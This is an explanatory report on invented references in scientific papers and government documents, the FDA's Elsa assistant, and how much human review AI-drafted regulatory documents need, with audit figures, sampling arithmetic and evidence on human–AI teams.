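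Others have counted invented references at computer science conferences, which publish peer-reviewed papers, much as journals do. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined three conferences on language technology: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a count by the software company GPTZero for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked NeurIPS and other conferences, including USENIX Security.

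| Count | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | Identifiers, then titles | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers, 2020 to August 2025 | Rise in titles that nobody can find | By August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central |
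| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers, 2024 and 2025 | Title search, then a manual check | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| GPTZero | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Automatic search, then a manual check | 53 papers (1.1%), with 100 invented references |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, 2025 | Automatic search, repeated on the web for doubtful cases | About one paper in 20 with at least two likely inventions |

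The two audits of PubMed Central produced very different counts of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues skipped references without an identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that they did not measure how many inventions their system missed, so their count is probably far too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because it includes titles that are untraceable for any other reason, such as a growing habit of citing works that databases don't index. Both groups nevertheless date the sharpest rise to mid-2024.

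The two NeurIPS counts also differ. GPTZero's staff confirmed each of their 100 cases, so their count is less likely to include false alarms, but it omits any case their software failed to flag. Russinovich and colleagues used only software, so some of their cases may be false alarms.

None of these counts proves that an LLM wrote a particular reference. Fraudulent "paper mills", which sell authorship of fake studies, may have invented some of them. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers whose wording suggested AI use, and LLMs do invent references when asked to provide them. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a permanent link to an article, for 33 of the 35. Of those links, 21 opened a real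 but unrelated article, so a checker who only confirmed that the link worked would accept those references.

Newer models still make up references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports a test in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 generated 300 references on the care of critically ill neurological patients, and 28.3% matched no publication. This rate is far higher than the rates in published papers, partly because many authors find their references in other ways and some correct what an LLM gives them.

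### How they got through

Several people handle a paper before it appears, but usually none of them is assigned to open every reference. The authors are responsible for the whole paper, which is why an LLM cannot be one of them, yet each can assume that a colleague has checked. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of nonexistent references among single authors and small teams, so extra co-authors may help. Senior authors on affected papers had also published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than those on similar papers, depending on the collection. Someone who knows a field less well is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

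Peer reviewers judge the research, and three to five of them had read each of the NeurIPS papers. The invented references are usually a small share of a paper's reference list. The typical paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample had 39 references, and their software flagged only one or two in about two thirds of the affected papers. Conferences also give reviewers many papers, often outside their own area, and some conferences penalise late reviews.

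The references look convincing as well. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on teaching computing, describes one with a real title and the right conference but the wrong authors. The people listed were all prominent in the field, so a reviewer who recognised them might have felt reassured.

Reviewers catch some invented references. The organisers of the ACL conference say their reviewers found many in 2026, but a later check found more in over 100 papers that had passed review.

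Editors and moderators let most nonexistent references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who screen papers but do not check their bibliographies. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of nonexistent references found in accepted ones, probably because careless papers have other faults too. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. Editors can make the same mistake in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors.

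Search engines can list papers that don't exist, because they build some of their entries from other papers' bibliographies. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for an unpublished, invented 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two real papers cite. Anyone checking a reference should therefore find the work itself on the publisher's or conference's website.

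### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The report that cited Cuijpers came from a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The 73-page report blamed chronic disease in children on overmedication and other causes. NOTUS reporters spent five days going through its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*.

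NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* identifies seven works cited in the MAHA report that did not seem to exist. NOTUS needed no special software to check the references. It asked the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes about a paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her, and she had not written it. The paper was also missing from the issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* named in the reference. For a paper on asthma drugs, a search for the exact title led only to the MAHA report itself.

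The reporters also asked researchers whether their real studies supported the report. The report had cited Mariana Figueiro's work when discussing screens and children's sleep. She replied that the study had involved college students.

NOTUS published its findings on Thursday 29 May 2025. Within hours, the White House posted a new version that replaced all seven references, five of them with entirely different sources, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*. A news article replaced Keyes's supposed paper. Officials soon changed at least 18 citations in total.

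Several of the new references were real papers that did not support the claims they were cited for. The original report had cited a nonexistent paper attributed to the lung specialist Harold Farber to show that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases. The new version dropped the figure and cited a real study by Farber as evidence of overprescribing. Farber had already warned that the study covered one insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015, and could not be reliably generalised to the whole country. The report also cited a study, now with the correct authors, title and journal, as evidence that school recess had declined since the 1970s, but the study compared the behaviour of eight- and nine-year-olds with and without recess.

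No official in NOTUS's accounts took personal responsibility. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, spoke of "formatting issues", and a health department spokesperson said the substance of the report had not changed. Earlier that week, the White House had marked some corrections in the text. It then removed those notes and stopped marking changes, so readers could no longer see what it had corrected. Leavitt could not say whether the department had used AI, and the department did not answer the question. NOTUS cites a *Washington Post* report that officials were removing traces of a chatbot from the text, which makes AI use likely. Nobody has explained who added the references or whether anyone checked them.

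### Elsa

The FDA, which belongs to the same department, launched Elsa in June 2025, an internal LLM assistant that helps staff read, summarise and write documents. That month the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", because it had to cite its sources. Walsh later told the regulatory news service RAPS that this applied only when staff worked from a library of documents. Otherwise, Elsa could make things up, like any other LLM.

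In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of them as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another complained of losing time to the extra vigilance, according to Futurism. The employees were anonymous and gave no error rate, and their accounts don't show that an invented study affected a drug decision. Even if Walsh was right about the library, Elsa could still misrepresent real studies, because a forced citation proves only that a document exists.

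Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Gizmodo reports that he also conceded Elsa could "potentially hallucinate". An agency spokesperson said that CNN had mischaracterised the information the FDA gave it.

In 2025 Walsh described the safeguards as training, pop-up reminders to verify, and several layers of staff who read each document. The stated requirement is now broader. In its announcement of Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, the FDA says that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". It does not explain how they do so or how it would know if they had not. Elsa can now generate documents, search the web through a secured service and draw on a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory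 Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the agency has also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

Athni worries most that the FDA may not have enough people to do this checking. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026. In July, after Makary and Walsh left, Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulation, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change in leadership.

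### Penalties and the price of checking

Conferences have reacted most strongly. In 2026 the organisers of ACL rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after software flagged suspicious references and senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist. The authors can submit again, but have to go through the whole process. ICLR, another AI conference, treats an invented reference as a breach of its ethics code and rejects the paper without review. At EMNLP, according to GPTZero, which checks the conference's submissions, one unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. A critical blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), by contrast describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain what to do about the 53 papers.

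The preprint server arXiv has announced bans for researchers who submit invented references, according to a *Nature* article cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Journals seem to do much less about papers they have already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit remained uncorrected.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes afterwards. An author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar without using an LLM, and one wrong reference rarely undermines the research for which reviewers accepted a paper. By the time ACL rejected its papers, reviewers had already put considerable work into them, and some authors may have booked their travel. Banning every author on a paper may also punish a student who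 had no part in the bibliography.

The reply is that authors have little excuse for skipping such a cheap check. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning one conference's papers at about $0.04 each. At that price, NeurIPS could have scanned all 5,290 papers it accepted in 2025 for about $210.

But that price doesn't include paying people to investigate the flags. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. Russinovich and colleagues' tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones. Asking a chatbot is not a reliable substitute for these tools. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 LLMs judged whether references were valid and were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

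Human checking can still take little time if the software flags few references. Sakai and colleagues' method flagged 4,104 references in 17,842 papers. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 342 hours, or just over a minute per paper. Most would be false alarms, since only a tenth of the flagged papers contained an invented reference. The method mainly covered references to arXiv and the ACL conferences, so a fuller check would take longer.

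Because references are easy to check, it makes more sense to check them early than to punish authors late. A conference could scan each paper on submission, send the authors the flagged references and give them a few days to produce the works or correct the entries. An author who copied a bad database entry would lose an hour. Rejection would be fair for anyone who ignored the warning, since they could hardly call the result an honest mistake. Journals could do the same before sending a paper to reviewers.

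However, authors can easily get around a rule that punishes only references to nonexistent works. They can replace an invented reference with a real one on roughly the same subject, as the White House did, and the software will pass it. To catch the mismatch, someone has to read the study on school recess and notice that it is about children's behaviour in class, not about whether schools have cut recess.

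## Deciding when less review is enough

A reviewer has to read closely to see that a real study doesn't support a claim, and nobody can read that closely for everything an LLM produces. In a test described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026), eight LLMs together took less than an hour to extract data that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. In the timed trial of human extractors, checking took about half as long as extracting. At that rate, checking all of the LLMs' work would take over 3,000 hours. The LLMs' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so a team could closely check the variables with low accuracy and check only a sample of the rest.

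### Sorting a document by risk

AMWA reports that Joshua Kim advised medical writers to sort AI drafts by risk and decide which get a full review and which get a spot check. His low-risk example is the ethics section of a CSR, which is mostly template text stating that an ethics committee approved the trial and that patients gave informed consent. His high-risk examples include the clinical overview, the part of a drug application that weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. Writing it requires judgement about what the data from all the trials mean.

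Kim asks for clear criteria but doesn't propose any. Four criteria are useful: how much harm an error could do, how much interpretation the passage needs, how easily a reviewer can trace the passage to a source, and how likely someone is to correct an error before it does harm.

| Passage | Harm from an error | Interpretation | Tracing | Later correction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section of a CSR | Usually small | Little | Easy, from approval letters and consent forms | Fairly likely | Sample |
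| Side-effect counts in a CSR | Serious | Little | Easy, since each number has a table | Possible, since regulators also get the tables | Check every number |
| Clinical overview | Serious | A great deal | Hard, since one sentence may rest on ten trials | Possible, but regulators may accept the argument | Full review, starting from the sources |
| Cleaning procedure in a factory | Serious | Some | Fairly easy, from the tested method | Unlikely before operators use it | Full review |

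Harm matters most, as a rough calculation shows. Checking a statement is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *d* is the reviewer's detection rate, *H* is the time an uncorrected error would cost, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose 1% of statements are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a check takes two minutes. Checking then pays if an error would cost more than 250 minutes. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the threshold rises to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. The company could stop checking the names of ethics committees, but it should still check the starting dose, because a mistake there could halt a trial for months. It could also injure someone, and no number of hours saved makes up for that.

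The possibility that someone will correct errors later is the weakest reason for a lighter check. Reviewers may relax when they know that someone else will look at the document, so a company should rely on a later check only if it knows which errors that check catches.

Section headings are only a rough guide to risk. An ethics section might say that patients signed a new consent form after two deaths, and a regulator would care a lot whether that was true. Tasks that look alike can also differ in risk. Drapeau compares two tasks that use the same model and records. In one, the model finds and summarises old deviation reports that resemble a new one, and in the other it suggests the probable cause. An investigator can check the summary by opening the reports, but the cause is a matter of judgement. A company also shouldn't leave the AI to sort work by risk. The tool that scored a packaging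 site's deviations too low was doing this, and its approvers didn't notice the mistake for months.

### Doing at least as well as people

Clause 4.3 of Europe's draft Annex 22, published by PIC/S, requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Under the draft, the manufacturer should therefore know how well the old process performed. The draft keeps LLMs out of critical work, so the clause was not written for them, but it is a sensible test for any company that wants to review less.

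However, few companies can state their human error rate. Drapeau claims that most have never measured it. He offers no data, but the claim is plausible because the old practice of passing or failing a document would not have produced an error rate. Even Takeda, which had human-written versions of the summaries in its test, didn't have them scored.

A company can still measure the error rate. It could mix 20 documents it approved before using AI with AI drafts, then have specialists check them all against their sources and rate any errors on the same severity scale. The specialists would miss some errors, but the comparison would be fair if they missed the same share in both groups. If errors in AI drafts are harder to spot because the wording sounds more confident, the AI will look more accurate than it is.

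The company also has to compare an unchecked AI draft with a human draft that has been through quality control, because releasing the AI draft unchecked would replace both the writer and quality control. Suppose a writer leaves 20 errors in a draft and quality control catches 80% of them, so four remain. An AI draft with ten errors has half as many as the writer's, but releasing it unchecked would leave ten errors in the final document instead of four. If quality control caught 80% of the AI's errors too, two would remain.

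"No decrease" can be a low standard. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test of data extraction, people working alone got 11.0% of the data wrong, so a model that got 10.9% wrong would pass. But a stricter standard that rejected this model would leave the company with the slightly worse human process. The more serious weakness of "no decrease" is that an average can hide a change in the kind of error. A model that makes half as many mistakes as people but sometimes omits a death should fail. Clause 4.2 lets a manufacturer set separate criteria for subgroups, and a company could do the same for its most dangerous errors.

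### How many clean statements are enough

Suppose a company wants to stop checking every statement in its ethics sections and will accept one major error per 100 statements. It draws 300 statements at random from recent drafts, and a specialist compares each with its source and finds no major error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean statements.

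This assumes that the specialist would have caught every major error in the sample. A specialist who finds only a third of them would come across an error in just one statement in 300 when the true rate is 1%, so a clean sample is much easier to get. The number of clean statements needed is

*n* ≈ 3 / (*p* × *d*)

where *p* is the highest error rate the company will accept and *d* is the detection rate. For a limit of 1% and a detection rate of a third, that gives 900.

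| Share of major errors the checker finds | Clean statements needed for a limit of 1% | Clean statements needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 375 | 3,750 |
| One third | 900 | 9,000 |

The company can estimate the detection rate by planting errors. But if the specialist never recognises a certain kind of error, reviewing a larger sample won't reveal it, and 9,000 statements marked clean are no evidence that the drafts are free of it.

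Even a major-error rate of 1% could mean an average of two major errors in a toxicology summary with 200 statements. To show that no more than about one summary in ten has a major error, the company has to show that the rate is no higher than 0.05%. That requires checking 6,000 statements, or 30 full summaries, and finding no major errors. If the checker finds only a third of the errors, it requires 90 summaries. A company that files two or three INDs a year won't collect that many before the technology changes, so it has no statistical basis for checking those summaries less. It could collect enough evidence for ethics sections, where a limit of 1% may be good enough.

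Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the rest is free of them. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents carried out a review of experiments on people working with AI, from the search to the statistics. A model from a different company rechecked the figures extracted from 30 of the 420 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. That is a good result, but even a perfect checker could have found no mistakes in those 30 papers if about 40 of the 420 (9.5%) contained one. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

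A company can easily mislead itself if it finds an error, fixes it and draws new samples until one has no errors, because it will eventually succeed by luck. If the true error rate is 1%, five samples of 300 statements give a 22% chance that at least one has no errors. The honest course is to count the error. One error in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the company would need to check about 470 statements in total, with no further errors, to bring that limit back to 1%.

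Errors also cluster within documents. An outdated table can make ten sentences wrong in one document and none in the next, so checking 300 statements from three documents gives much weaker evidence than checking one statement from each of 300 documents.

Most importantly, sampling statements from the drafts can't reveal omissions. To measure omissions, the company has to start with the study reports, sample 300 findings that belong in the documents, and check whether each one appears in the drafts.

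### When the count starts again

These calculations apply only to new drafts produced by the same process as the sample. A new model can make different mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out less from intensive-care notes than its predecessor, but it may have added more. A new template can also lead to different mistakes. Sample letters led Llama to copy one patient's drugs into another's letter. A new type of document is riskier still. The tool that correctly extracted most of the health-economics data found only 17 of 61 articles when researchers used it for screening.

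Clause 10.1 of the draft Annex 22 is based on the same logic. A manufacturer must assess whether any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process requires a new test, and must fully justify any decision not to run one.

Repeating the full test after every model change can be wasteful. Newer models are usually better, and a company could reasonably accept a shorter test for low-risk text. It could keep a set of sources with expert-checked answers, run each new version on them and look at what changed. But if the company's limit depends on 300 clean statements, all 300 must come from the new version. A team that checks 60 statements a month takes five months to reach 300 and 15 months to reach 900. If the vendor replaces its model twice a year, the team will never finish the larger sample for any version.

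### The case for releasing drafts unchecked

In August 2026 JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work without supervision in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

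Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that people often override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that experts do so most. It cites chess as a parallel. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone were better than the best teams of humans and computers.

Medicine has examples too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a trial of 900 people, an automated system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease met the targets set for FDA review without a specialist rereading its results. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings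 were no more common.

The case for less review of documents is stronger than most published error rates suggest, because those rates come from older models. In a test published in 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 82% of the items from surgical articles fully right. The later extraction by Vaccaro and colleagues, using GPT-6 Astra, had no wrong figures in the papers that the second model rechecked. The items differed, so these results don't measure progress, but it would be a mistake to base today's level of review on GPT-4 Turbo's failures. Models can also check one another's work for a few dollars per batch of articles, and fatigue and deadlines don't affect their checking.

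*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread between individual results. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

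| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one of the experiments, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 90% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it override the AI when they shouldn't.

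The gain that human-AI pairs showed in creating content is uncertain support for AI drafting. It is based on 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. It also may not apply to review. A writer who produces a report with an LLM is creating content, but a specialist who accepts or rejects each statement in a finished draft is making decisions, the kind of task in which pairs did worse.

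The 2024 analysis is also dated. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that it mostly covers classification systems that predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, but the 2026 review of generative AI found a loss again. Across only 54 experiments, human-AI pairs scored −0.35 relative to the better of the two alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The review gives no separate figure for creating content, so it doesn't settle whether that exception still holds.

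### Replies to that case

The average loss depends on whether the human or the AI is better alone, and for documents that varies. Clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration wrote better notes than 11 AI scribes, but a smaller clinic trial had the opposite result. A document reviewer can also check the draft against its source, which is an advantage over someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake. Doctors who reviewed dictated notes halved the clinically significant errors.

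The experiment closest to document review supports both sides. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce the main results and look for coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT. The teams without AI also found significantly more major errors than the assisted teams.

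People therefore mattered a great deal, but they were better at finding serious errors without the AI's help. This supports having specialists work from the sources first, but gives little reason to remove them. The teams worked in 2024, and today's models would do far better than 37%, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised AI in December 2026. It is better evidence about how people perform, because that has changed less since 2024.

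How people and AI share the work seems to matter too. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this was a correlation. Sorting by risk divides the work in much the same way, since the AI writes the template passages while specialists concentrate on the interpretation.

People may also need to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants completed about 30 trials in a single session and never learned whether they had been right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in the few studies that gave such feedback (+0.12, versus −0.17 without it), but neither figure was clearly different from zero and no study deliberately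 varied the feedback. Most document reviewers get no feedback either, since they seldom learn what they missed.

Models that check one another can make the same errors, as the test on brain-imaging articles showed, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own pipeline. A document can therefore still contain errors when the models agree.

Rare but serious omissions are the hardest problem for automated release. If one toxicology summary in 200 leaves out a death, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 summaries a company releases has this error, and its record would look perfect. A person who lists the deaths from each study report before reading the draft would catch the omission the first time it occurred. This takes a few minutes.

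Quality scores won't reveal the problem either. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which clinicians worked with LLMs and found that the quality of documentation improved, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26–36%. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, describes a trial in Kenyan clinics where an LLM improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed as often as before. Before AI replaces anyone, Ranji wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

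The American Medical Association takes the opposite view from the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He argued that nobody with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. That argument is about what patients want and has little bearing on who should check a CSR's ethics section.

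The stronger form of the argument is that somebody has to answer for the text. This doesn't always require a person to read every line. A head of quality could answer for the error limit, the sampling and the decision to keep using the tool, much as a factory manager answers for tablets that nobody inspected one by one. The signature should then record approval, not a review that never took place. But if an unread sentence turns out to be wrong, the head of quality can only explain why nobody read it. A regulator might accept that explanation for a mistake in a committee's address, but would not accept it for a wrong dose that harmed a patient. American law already requires the quality unit to approve or reject every manufacturing procedure that affects the drug, so sampling alone would not be enough for those.

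Making automated release safe could also cost more than it saves. The EMA asked experts before its Annex 22 workshop whether the guardrails for some critical tasks would be so burdensome that manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI for them. A company that needs 6,000 clean statements, a set of planted errors and a new test for every model version may find it cheaper to have a toxicologist read the summary.

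### Whether reviewers who stop writing lose their skill

People who correct AI drafts get less practice at writing, and they might gradually lose the knowledge that makes them good reviewers. The clearest figures on skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a 2025 study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward.

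That is a fall of about a fifth, but Sánchez's 2026 review treats it as a signal that needs further research. The figure comes from one before-and-after study, so something else, such as a change in the patients, might explain the fall. The AI also raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial, so a hospital that always has it running might still detect more overall, even if its doctors become somewhat less skilled.

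Document review offers no such compensation, because its purpose is to catch the AI's errors. The comparison is looser in other ways. Finding an adenoma is a visual skill that doctors use all day, whereas a toxicologist needs to know what belongs in a summary and which findings would worry a regulator. A toxicologist who still reads study reports and designs studies will keep much of that knowledge without writing summaries, but one who only edits drafts may not. The colonoscopy study can't show whether that loss would happen, or how quickly.

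Skill loss is also different from unfamiliarity with a particular case. The Toronto doctors who remembered their patients less well, and the reviewers who have to learn a trial from a finished report, can fill those gaps by reading the sources. Losing a skill would affect every document they review.

Newcomers may be the greater concern, since they might never acquire the skill. A medical writer who starts work in 2026, for example, may never draft a CSR from the tables. In the mammography experiment, wrong AI ratings misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones, who had learned to read images without AI.

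Emanuel and his co-authors count skill loss as a reason to hand more work to AI, because losing skills would widen the gap between AI and physicians. But as long as people have to sign the documents, skill loss is also a reason to keep those people in practice. A company could have its specialists write one document in ten from the sources, without seeing an AI draft. Comparing their version with the AI's would show what each had left out, and the same documents would supply the human error rate that clause 4.3 calls for. By Merck's figures, this would take about 100 of the 1,000 hours that AI saves on ten reports.
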